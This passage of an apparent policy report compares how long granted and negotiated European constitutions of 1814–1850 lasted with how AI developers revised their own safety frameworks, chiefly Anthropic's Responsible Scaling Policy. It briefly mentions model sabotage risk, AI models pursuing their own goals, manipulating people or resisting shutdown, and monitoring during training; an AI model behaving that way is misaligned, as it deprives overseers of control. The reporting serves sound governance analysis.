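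This argument counts against promises a developer makes alone and in favour of agreements among rivals. It doesn't support the idea that authorship is unimportant, because what each developer is willing to promise depends on what the others have promised. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, but conclude that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for such regulation. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act.

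Karnofsky doubts that a unilateral pause would have worked in the political climate of early 2026. He expects the company would have looked deluded, and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He describes a "grey zone", possibly a very wide one, in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince others that they are dangerous. A promise to stop as soon as safety becomes doubtful would take effect at the start of that zone, when few people would understand the reason. He thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

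Karnofsky is also less optimistic about agreements than the phrase "collective action problem" suggests. The payoffs in the example form a prisoner's dilemma, and he strongly believes that the current situation doesn't fit that model. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would rather everyone continued than everyone stopped, it has no reason to sign an agreement to stop. Only an authority that could compel it to stop would help, so governments are more promising counterparties than rival companies.

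Anthropic has tried to get some of the benefits of an agreement without making one. Its promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has, or is about to have, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

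Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold, and expects to often lack the information to tell. If two careless developers each promised to match the other once the other was safe, neither would ever have to do anything. Karnofsky thinks these promises do little good or harm as written, and that solving a coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

In September, Anthropic's leader, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace". Part of his plan is for democratic governments to work with the industry to govern how fast AI advances. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

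OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in November. Developers would each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text before its later training. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, though he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Since each company would adopt the limits individually, they would be matching octrois, and any company could withdraw its own unless it had agreed with the others not to.

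An actual agreement among rivals would have its own problems. Antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and the industry has asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. An agreement that slowed everyone equally might suit the leading company, so the fact that several competitors had signed it would not show that it protected anyone else.

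### Points in dispute

Both sides can accept that an author will eventually drop a rule that has become a burden, unless somebody penalizes them for it. They mainly disagree about whether rules imposed by leadership are dropped sooner than negotiated ones that are equally burdensome and equally well enforced. If authorship doesn't matter, the two kinds should last equally long.

They also disagree about whether signing a promise makes a company more likely to keep it when nobody enforces it. One could compare how often companies keep signed and unsigned promises that carry no penalty, but the companies that sign may be the ones that would have kept their promises anyway.

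The most direct way to test whether negotiation weakens a rule's content would be to compare drafts from before and after the talks. The drafts would have to come from several kinds of negotiation, since a union, a government and a group of competitors want different things.

The last disagreement is over whether companies are enough like states for constitutional history to be a guide. The collective-action argument gives some reason for doubt, because a developer that keeps its safety rules can lose customers to competitors, and Louis XVIII faced no such pressure to abandon his Charter. If competition is the main reason developers withdraw their safety rules, rules that survived under kings might not survive in the AI industry.

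## How long granted and agreed constitutions lasted

If authorship matters, constitutions granted by a monarch alone should have failed sooner than those made or negotiated by an assembly. The table gives the lifetimes of seventeen constitutions from 1814 to 1850, when both methods were common in Europe. "Estates" are assemblies of nobles, clergy, towns and sometimes farmers. The figures are rounded and exclude periods when a constitution was suspended.

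| Constitution | Type | Maker | Years in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, June 1814 | Granted | Louis XVIII | 16 | Revolution of July 1830 |
| Bavaria, May 1818 | Granted | The king | 100 | Revolution of November 1918 |
| Baden, August 1818 | Granted | The grand duke | 100 | Revolution of November 1918 |
| Portugal, April 1826 | Granted | Pedro IV | 72 | Republican revolution of October 1910 |
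| Spain, April 1834 | Granted | The regent, Maria Christina | 2 | Mutinous soldiers made her restore the 1812 constitution |
| Two Sicilies, February 1848 | Granted | Ferdinand II | 1 | He dissolved parliament in 1849 and never called another |
| Tuscany, February 1848 | Granted | Leopold II | 3 | He suspended it in 1850 and repealed it in 1852 |
| Piedmont-Sardinia, March 1848 | Granted | Carlo Alberto | 100 | Italy's republican constitution replaced it in January 1948 |
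| Austria, March 1849 | Granted | Franz Joseph | 3 | He repealed it in December 1851 |
| Norway, May 1814 | Agreed | An elected assembly | 212 | Still in force |
| Württemberg, September 1819 | Agreed | The king and the estates | 99 | Revolution of November 1918 |
| France, August 1830 | Agreed | The chambers and Louis-Philippe | 18 | Revolution of February 1848 |
| Electoral Hesse, January 1831 | Agreed | The elector and the estates | 26 | The elector replaced it in 1852; it returned in 1862 and ended when Prussia annexed the state in 1866 |
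| Belgium, February 1831 | Agreed | An elected congress | 195 | Still in force |
| Luxembourg, July 1848 | Agreed | An elected assembly and the grand duke | 8 | William III's coup of November 1856 |
| Hanover, September 1833 | Mixed | The estates and William IV, who made the last changes alone | 4 | King Ernst August annulled it in November 1837 |
| Prussia, December 1848 and January 1850 | Mixed | The king, then both chambers | 69 | Revolution of November 1918 |

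Gerkrath gives both 1946 and 1948 as the end of Piedmont's constitution, the Statuto Albertino. Italians voted to abolish the monarchy in 1946, but no new constitution replaced the Statuto until 1 January 1948, so the table uses the later date. It also dates Prussia's constitution from 1850, when the king confirmed the revised text.

Granted constitutions lasted a median of 16 years and agreed ones a median of 62.5, the midpoint between Electoral Hesse and Württemberg. This large difference depends on how we classify the two mixed cases. Hanover's constitution was mostly negotiated, and counting it as agreed lowers the agreed median to 26 years. Prussia's began as a grant, and counting it as granted raises the granted median to 42.5. Neither choice is unreasonable, and making both would put the granted median above the agreed one.

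We can also compare each of the six agreed constitutions with each of the nine granted ones, leaving out the mixed cases. The agreed constitution lasted longer in 38 of the 54 pairs. If there were no underlying difference, we would expect about 27, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction roughly one time in five.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the cases are not independent. The rulers of Austria, Tuscany and the Two Sicilies withdrew their constitutions in the reaction that followed the revolutions of 1848. Four German constitutions ended in November 1918, when Germany lost the First World War. The list also leaves out the constitution the Austrian emperor granted in April 1848 and withdrew in July, and the one the Tsar granted to Poland in 1815 and replaced after an uprising. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the medians.

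### Württemberg and its neighbours

King Frederick of Württemberg abolished his country's old estates at the end of 1805. In March 1815 he summoned a new assembly and presented it with a finished constitution, which it refused. Württemberg's estates had held written rights since a treaty of 1514, and the assembly demanded that any new constitution start from "the good old law". In its view, the king was offering as a gift what already belonged to the country by contract.

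Frederick died in 1816. His son William I offered a more generous draft, but the assembly rejected that too, in June 1817. The king and a newly elected assembly did not conclude a pact until September 1819. Both sides had reason to hurry, because the larger German governments had just agreed at Carlsbad to restrict the press and the universities, and might have turned to constitutions next.

The rulers of Bavaria and Baden, who were in much the same position as the king of Württemberg, had granted their constitutions the year before. According to Gerkrath, the southern German rulers usually wanted to unite newly acquired territory, repair the state's finances and show that the state was sovereign. In all three countries an amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

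These are probably the best-matched cases in the table. The negotiated constitution lasted 99 years and the two granted ones lasted 100, so who wrote the text seems to have mattered little once the ruler needed consent to change it. But a lost war ended all three, so we cannot tell which would otherwise have failed first.

### Article 14 and the July ordinances

In France, a granted constitution was followed directly by an agreed one with very similar content. In March 1830, a majority of the Chamber of Deputies told Charles X that it had no confidence in his ministers. He dissolved the Chamber, and voters elected an even larger opposition. On 25 July he signed the ordinances he based on Article 14 of the Charter.

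The ordinances barred newspapers from publishing without the government's permission. They dissolved the new Chamber before it had met, cut the number of deputies, and changed the voting rules so that many merchants and manufacturers lost the vote.

Parisians began to build barricades on 27 July, and within three days the army had lost the city. Charles abdicated on 2 August. The chambers then revised the Charter and offered the throne to his cousin Louis-Philippe, who swore to observe the new text on 9 August. The chambers had removed the preamble in which Louis XVIII granted the Charter and rewritten Article 14, the clause Charles had used. The king could still issue ordinances to carry out the laws, but could never suspend a law or exempt anyone from it. AI developers have also written escape clauses, though these differ from Article 14 in who can respond when one is used.

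The agreed Charter of 1830 outlasted the granted one by less than two years. Louis-Philippe didn't try to overthrow it, but he fell in February 1848 because his government refused for years to extend the vote beyond a small number of wealthy men, and then banned a banquet where the opposition planned to demand reform. Needing parliament's consent did not save the constitution, because most of the country had no part in electing that parliament. The German pacts had a similar weakness. According to Gerkrath, less than 1 per cent of the population could vote for the lower house in the German monarchies.

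### A grant that lasted 72 years

Emperor Pedro of Brazil inherited the Portuguese throne in March 1826. He granted Portugal a constitution, the Charter, on 29 April and gave up the crown a few days later in favour of his young daughter Maria. His brother Miguel became regent in February 1828, swore to keep the Charter, and within months had himself proclaimed king and ruled without it. Pedro returned to Europe, won a civil war and restored the Charter in 1834.

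The Charter failed again two years later, this time because radicals in Lisbon wanted more than it granted. They brought back the constitution that an elected assembly had written in 1822. Another elected assembly then produced a compromise, which the queen accepted in 1838. This was a pact in the strict sense, and it lasted less than four years. In 1842 a minister, Costa Cabral, led a revolt that restored the Charter, which then remained in force until Portugal became a republic in 1910.

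Gerkrath notes that the Charter lasted longer than any of the other constitutions Portugal has had since 1822. A text that a monarch and his adviser wrote in a few days therefore outlasted two written by elected assemblies in the same country. This counts against the idea that authorship decides how long a constitution lasts, but two possible explanations have nothing to do with authorship.

One possible explanation is that the Charter placed few limits on the monarch. It gave the Crown a "moderating power", a fourth branch of government. The monarch could veto any law outright, appoint members of the upper house, dissolve the lower one, dismiss the government and suspend judges. A ruler with these powers seldom needs to break the constitution, so the Charter may have survived for the same reason that a lenient safety rule would.

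The other explanation is that the Charter was amended. An act of 1852 introduced direct elections, which many of the Charter's opponents had wanted, and the main parties stopped fighting over which constitution the country should have. Portuguese politicians had in effect negotiated the Charter's terms, 26 years after Pedro granted it.

### Austria after the revolution

In October 1848 the Austrian army crushed an uprising in Vienna. The country's first elected parliament had moved to Kremsier, in Moravia, where its committee was drafting a constitution. On 4 March 1849 Franz Joseph, who had become emperor in December at eighteen, instead granted a constitution drafted by his interior minister, Count Franz Stadion. Soldiers closed the parliament three days later.

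The grant was generous on paper, promising an elected parliament for the whole empire and giving it a part in any amendment. But Franz Joseph was still at war with Hungary, which had its own government and would soon declare independence, and he faced another attack by Piedmont in northern Italy. The Piedmontese lost within weeks, and the Hungarians surrendered in August 1849, after Russia sent an army to help Franz Joseph.

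The emperor never called the parliament. In August 1851 he announced that ministers were responsible to him alone, and on 31 December he repealed the constitution. Gerkrath describes the repeal as part of a return to absolute rule that had been under way since the defeat of the Vienna uprising. If so, the emperor was already ceasing to need the constitution when he granted it. The requirement that parliament consent to amendments gave no protection, since there was no parliament to object.

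In December 1848 the Prussian king dissolved an elected assembly and granted a constitution, as Franz Joseph did three months later. Unlike Franz Joseph, he kept it. In May 1849 he changed the election law by decree to give the richest taxpayers' votes far more weight, and the lower house elected under that law helped revise the constitution. The version he confirmed in 1850 suited him reasonably well.

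### Hanover

In May 1832 William IV, king of both Britain and Hanover, sent the Hanoverian estates a set of principles for a new constitution, and they debated a draft at length. He published the constitution from Windsor Castle on 26 September 1833. HIS-Data's *Grundgesetz des Königreichs Hannover* reproduces the patent, or royal proclamation, in which he told the estates that he had confirmed most of their proposals but had found it necessary to alter the draft "in only a few points", and went through fourteen such points.

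Several of William's changes mattered. He refused the estates' request that less money go to the Crown. He struck out a limit on using the army for interests foreign to the kingdom, and a provision for the estates' auditors to keep a running overview of the state's finances, which he thought might lead them to interfere in the administration. He also refused to let the courts judge how he exercised his sovereign rights. He then confirmed the altered text and ordered it into force without sending it back for another vote.

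William died in June 1837. His niece Victoria succeeded him in Britain, but Hanover did not allow a woman to inherit, so its crown went to his brother Ernst August. On 5 July the new king announced that he did not consider himself bound by the constitution, because nobody had asked for his consent as heir. He annulled it on 1 November, and the kingdom went back to its constitution of 1819, under which the estates had much less power.

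William's late changes seem to have supplied part of the pretext. Ernst August is usually reported to have argued in his patent of 1 November that the constitution was never validly agreed, since the estates had not approved the final text William published. On that view, Article 56 of the Vienna Final Act protected the constitution of 1819 against unconstitutional changes, and it was William who had broken the law. But this was probably not Ernst August's motive, since he had objected to the constitution on other grounds in July and had a financial reason to want it gone. The constitution had merged the royal treasury with the state's from July 1834, which gave the estates more say over money that earlier kings had controlled themselves.

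The argument is also strange, because nearly all of William's changes had favoured the Crown, and his brother was using them to free the Crown from the rest of the constitution. Still, if one side alone makes the last edits to any agreed rule, it gives its successors an excuse to deny that there was ever an agreement.

The seven Göttingen professors signed their protest on 18 November. Gerkrath and *Der Hannoversche Verfassungskonflikt*, from Universität Leipzig, both date it to 18 September, but the king had not yet annulled the constitution then. Friedrich Christoph Dahlmann, a historian who had helped to draft the constitution, wrote the protest. He had tried that summer to persuade his colleagues to oppose the king, but none had agreed. After the annulment six joined him, including Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm.

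The seven argued that they were still bound by their oath to the constitution. They could argue this because the estates had asked for officials to swear to uphold the constitution, and William had agreed in the thirteenth of his fourteen points. He added that everyone already in office should count as having sworn. Ernst August claimed the power to release them from the oath, but the seven did not accept his claim.

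Students made hundreds or perhaps thousands of copies of the protest and sent them across Germany. The university court questioned the professors on 4 December, and ten days later the king dismissed them. He banished three of them: Dahlmann, Jacob Grimm and the historian Georg Gottfried Gervinus. The protest made the seven professors famous but didn't restore the constitution.

That left the German Confederation, whose federal assembly was supposed to uphold Article 56. Some member states protested against the king's actions, but in September 1839 a majority of the assembly, led by Austria and Prussia, found no reason in federal law to intervene in Hanover's internal affairs. The king meanwhile negotiated with the estates he had recalled under the 1819 rules, and in 1840 they accepted a new constitution. According to Universität Leipzig, only the king could propose laws under it, he had broad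 powers to issue emergency decrees, and his ministers did not answer to the estates. Formally it was an agreed constitution, though the estates had negotiated it with a king who had already revoked one he disliked.

The Confederation was capable of acting. Hanover adopted a more liberal revision of its constitution in 1848, and the Confederation restored the 1840 text in 1855, according to a chapter heading in Meier's *Hannoversche Verfassungs- und Verwaltungsgeschichte 1680-1866*.

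### When rulers withdrew their constitutions

The Confederation also helped end the agreed constitution of Electoral Hesse, a small state around Kassel. In 1850 the elector tried to collect taxes that the estates had not approved. Officials would not collect them, the courts ruled against him, and most of the army's officers, who had sworn an oath to the constitution, asked to be discharged. This resistance failed because Austrian and Bavarian troops marched in on the Confederation's behalf. In 1852 the federal assembly declared the constitution incompatible with federal law, and the elector issued a new one.

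Gerkrath reports that William III of Luxembourg likewise justified his 1856 coup partly by his duty to follow the Confederation's principles. In all three states where a ruler withdrew a constitution that was agreed or mostly agreed, the body that might have enforced it did nothing or took the ruler's side, so an outside enforcer protects a rule only while it wants the rule to survive.

Rulers set aside granted constitutions about as often as agreed ones. They set aside four of the nine grants in the table (44 per cent), at least for a time, in Austria, Tuscany, the Two Sicilies and, under Miguel, Portugal. If we count Hanover's constitution as agreed, they set aside three of the seven agreed constitutions (43 per cent). If we also counted attempts, Charles X's would bring the number of grants set aside to five.

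However, rulers withdrew granted constitutions much sooner than agreed ones. All four rulers who withdrew grants did so within three years, whereas the agreed constitutions had lasted 4 years in Hanover, 8 in Luxembourg and 21 in Electoral Hesse. This fits the claim that a rule its author can change alone is withdrawn sooner. These cases test that claim better than the medians, which also include constitutions ended by revolutions and a world war. But seven cases are very few, and the four quick withdrawals could have another cause.

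### Evidence from 935 constitutions

The largest study of how long constitutions last, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), covers 935 constitutions from more than 200 countries between 1789 and 2005. It found a median lifespan of 19 years, counting a constitution as ended when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following the constitution's amendment procedure.

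In their theory, a constitution is a bargain that the parties keep as long as they prefer it to the alternatives. They expected three features of its design to help:

- **Inclusion** is how far different groups take part in making the constitution and in political life under it. People who took part know what the text says and may be attached to it, so they are more likely to defend it.
- **Flexibility** is how easily the constitution can adapt, through formal amendment or through reinterpretation by courts. If it can't adapt, people who need a change have to replace it.
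- **Specificity** is how much detail it contains and how many subjects it covers. Detail makes violations easier to recognise. It also takes effort to negotiate, which makes the parties less willing to start again.

All three features were associated with longer-lasting constitutions. A statistical model predicted a life expectancy of 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 for the most inclusive, but these figures are for the two extremes, not for typical constitutions. Constitutions with more detail and a wider scope were also more likely to last, which surprised many lawyers, who tend to admire short, general texts. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, admit that the US constitution, the oldest still in force, does badly on all three features. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and died at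 122.

An earlier draft, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), explains more of the method. It used 792 constitutions to estimate the risk that each would end in a given year if it had survived until then, accounting for wars, coups, changes of leader and other shocks. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, half had ended by year 18, and 19 per cent lasted 50 years.

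Flexibility had one of the largest effects on a constitution's lifespan in the draft. To measure it, Elkins and colleagues estimated how much each kind of amendment procedure raised the chance of an amendment, holding other conditions constant. A constitution that was easy to amend by this measure had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, while one that was hard to amend had a 13 per cent chance.

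Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, report that of the 37 constitutions written between 1789 and 1814, only the American and the Norwegian survive. Voters in local parishes across Norway chose the assembly that wrote theirs, and 37 of its 112 members were peasants. Norwegians have since amended the constitution 316 times, extended the vote from property owners and officials to all adults, and turned a monarchy in which the king governed into a parliamentary democracy.

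But the finding on flexibility depends partly on how survival is defined. The study counts a constitution as surviving even if a government has weakened it by amendment, whereas this report would count it as withdrawn. By the study's method, a developer's safety framework would count as a single surviving rule through any number of new versions, no matter how much the company had removed from it.

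Yaniv Roznai's review of the book raises the related objection that a constitution can last a long time without having much effect on the government. The Statuto Albertino, for example, was in force throughout Mussolini's dictatorship and protected hardly anybody for at least nineteen of its hundred years.

Inclusion is the feature closest to the difference between an octroi and a pact, but it is not the same thing. The 2007 draft did not directly measure who took part in writing a constitution, so it used substitutes, such as whether the public ratified the constitution or elected the convention that did, and whether a foreign power had recently occupied the country. Public ratification lengthened a constitution's life only in democracies. Elkins and colleagues think this is because a referendum under a dictator gives a constitution no real legitimacy. A king's agreement with estates that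 represent very few people might also give a constitution little legitimacy.

New Hampshire's first two constitutions allow a comparison within one state. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman, 2014) reports that the legislature adopted a short constitution in January 1776 without asking the voters, and included no way to amend it. It lasted eight years. Town meetings rejected successive drafts of its replacement until one won two thirds of the vote. That constitution took effect in 1784 and is still in force. But the first constitution's drafters had intended it to last only until the quarrel with Britain was over, so its short life may have had little to do with how it was made. Friedman calls his essay a thought experiment rather than a conclusive study.

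### Fear that passes

A more serious problem with all these comparisons is that whatever makes a ruler grant a constitution rather than negotiate one may also determine how long he keeps it. A ruler who faces a sudden uprising has good reason to grant something quickly, before an assembly can meet and demand more, and that pressure often passes soon, as it did in Tuscany and the Two Sicilies. A ruler whose opponents have lasting power, for instance because they control taxes, will have to negotiate, and will still need their cooperation ten years later. Pacts would then outlast grants even if authorship had no effect on how long a constitution lasted.

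Some invented numbers show how large this distortion could be. Suppose ten rulers face pressure that soon passes, and eight of them grant a constitution while two negotiate one. Ten others face lasting pressure, and two grant a constitution while eight negotiate one. Whether granted or negotiated, three quarters of the constitutions made under passing pressure fail within ten years, compared with a quarter of those made under lasting pressure.

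| | Made under passing pressure | Made under lasting pressure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten grants | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Ten pacts | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |

In this example, the grants fail almost twice as often as the pacts, although authorship makes no difference. Only comparing grants and pacts made under the same kind of pressure would show this. Elkins and colleagues account for shocks during a constitution's life, but they do not measure whether its makers acted out of a fear that would soon pass.

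The table allows a rough version of that comparison. Nine of its constitutions date from during or just after a revolt or civil war, leaving aside the two mixed ones and Norway's, which came out of a struggle for independence. The five grants among the nine (Spain, Austria and the three Italian states) lasted a median of 3 years, and the four pacts (France in 1830, Belgium, Electoral Hesse and Luxembourg) lasted a median of 22. The constitutions made in calmer conditions show no such gap. The grants in Bavaria, Baden and Portugal lasted 100, 100 and 72 years, and Württemberg's pact lasted 99.

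Among constitutions made in times of revolt, the agreed ones still lasted longer than the granted ones, but the rulers were not under equal pressure. In France and Belgium the revolutionaries had won and the old king had lost his throne there, so he could not withdraw anything. In Electoral Hesse and Luxembourg the ruling families stayed, which makes them the fairest comparison with Austria, Tuscany and the Two Sicilies. They kept their agreements for 21 and 8 years, while the grants lasted three years or less. This is some evidence, though from only two small states, that an agreement slows a ruler down after the danger to him has passed.

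Piedmont shows that a constitution granted in fear can also last. The rulers of the Two Sicilies, Tuscany and Piedmont all granted constitutions within four weeks in early 1848, for similar reasons. A year later the Austrians defeated Piedmont, and its king, Carlo Alberto, abdicated. His son Victor Emmanuel II could probably have withdrawn Piedmont's constitution, the Statuto, as his neighbours withdrew theirs. He kept it, and Piedmont became the only Italian state with a working parliament. Liberals from the rest of Italy moved there and came to see its king as the natural leader of a united country. He became king of Italy in 1861, and by then he had gained more from the Statuto than his father had given up by granting it.

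## What happened to safety rules that AI developers wrote alone

The rulers who withdrew constitutions they had granted all did so within three years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest AI safety framework, turned three in September 2026 and is still in force, in its ninth version. But its best-known promise, that Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind its models, lasted 29 months.

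### The pause commitment and its early revisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter protections against misuse and theft for more capable models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its protections.

Some of Anthropic's staff defended this as a firm commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an exchange in which a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". He added that Anthropic had promised to work out, by the time it reached the third level, what would make it stop after that.

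Anthropic soon widened the escape clause. In the first version, its example of an emergency was a bad actor so reckless that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help prevent. From October 2024, an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards was enough, because Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. The company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but no outsider had to agree that the conditions were met.

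Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had not fully kept the policy in its first year. According to *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in other tests. In one area, it had designed the tests without the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. It responded partly by changing the policy to allow six months between rounds of testing instead of three and to no longer require the margin.

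In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching it, much the same promise that Hubinger had cited in reply to his critic. In May it decided that its third-level security need not withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees who try to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that jailbreaks were a likelier cause of this than theft. The reason is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had to meet its third-level standard.

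### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the pause commitment, arguing that a developer that stops alone may achieve nothing if its rivals carry on. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strong future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

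Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Under the old policy, once a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

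This is the clearest case in Anthropic's record of a rule that disappeared shortly before it would have applied. However, the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The public therefore lost less information than the change in the text suggests.

References to cyber operations disappeared too. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without making them a formal category, and Williams and Freund guess that the company had come to think they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By August, cyber capabilities were the main reason OpenAI was holding back a model.

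The company lowered none of its existing safeguards, including its third-level protections. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Two new kinds of document partly replaced the old commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it calls "not hard commitments". It has met some of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that by October 2026 it had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule.

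Version 3.0 also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its competitors' models make the world dangerous anyway. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic had used a similar argument about competitors to justify rewriting the policy, but it only had to consult the Trust about that change.

Anthropic's board had to approve the rewrite, but employees had no vote, and neither did the eleven companies that had adopted similar frameworks or the governments that had based laws on those frameworks. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so Anthropic's leadership both amends the rule and decides what it means, much as Charles X claimed the right to do with the Charter.

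The table classifies all eight revisions. Most of them made the policy stricter in some respects, including several that weakened it in others.

| Version | Weaker | Stricter or clearer | Form of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent testing; wider escape clause | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; more outside advice | Amendment, after minor neglect |
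| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Amendment |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Third-level security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Amendment |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; fewer thresholds; future security standard becomes a recommendation | Risk Reports; Roadmap; a veto for the Trust in one situation | Repeal of the pause commitment; amendment of other rules |
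| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing | Clearer research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause | None |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, not all cleared staff, see unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public reports | Amendment |

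Anthropic never announced that it was using the escape clause. It did not need to, because it could change the policy first.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He relies mainly on Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers.

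On this view, the company benefited from making the promise. Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong writer, recalls hearing in 2022 that he should worry less because Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI. When that assurance lapsed, people at the company pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Researchers may have joined Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, because of commitments it later dropped.

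Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is a fair reading, since the company reserved the right to revise the policy. But a critic who asked when the company would actually pause probably wanted to know more than what the current text said.

Williams and Freund take the more favourable view that Anthropic corrected a mistake. As they see it, Anthropic could have honoured the commitment, but it expected to fall behind if it did. It could also have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to play down how much danger its own models added. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. Because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, they also thought less had been lost than other critics did.

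The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, though he would hold the company accountable for promising it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, concedes that the company misjudged what the political environment would be like.

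So the dispute is mostly about blame. On either account, Anthropic withdrew the commitment, and honest reasons for doing so do not help anyone who was relying on it. Anthropic withdrew it even sooner than Hermle and Leicht had predicted, at a point when it only expected the commitment to become inconvenient. Anthropic concedes in its own text that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went on, "has not yet arisen".

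### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a trial version in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that the company tracks. It also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But OpenAI also began to track whether its models could improve themselves, and it required written reports on its safeguards.

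In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because the old one no longer suited its models. Constantin reports that most of the text still dated from 2023. The first new rule is strict: it requires automated monitoring of all the company's more capable models throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The monitor samples every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required, which is a substantial sacrifice for the company.

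Safety rules also depend on the people who apply them. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI may be starting to neglect its rules, though a company can reorganise a team and still do the work.

Google DeepMind made its decisive change a year before Anthropic did, and it attracted much less notice. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the right protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. This amendment weakened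 the framework and also gave the company an escape clause. In September 2025 it made the framework stricter by adding the risks that a model might manipulate people on a large scale or resist attempts to shut it down, and by extending its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, already contained an escape clause. It requires Meta to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk and to protect that model against theft, but the protection need only go as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Because of this condition, Meta will seldom have to amend its promise to protect the model.

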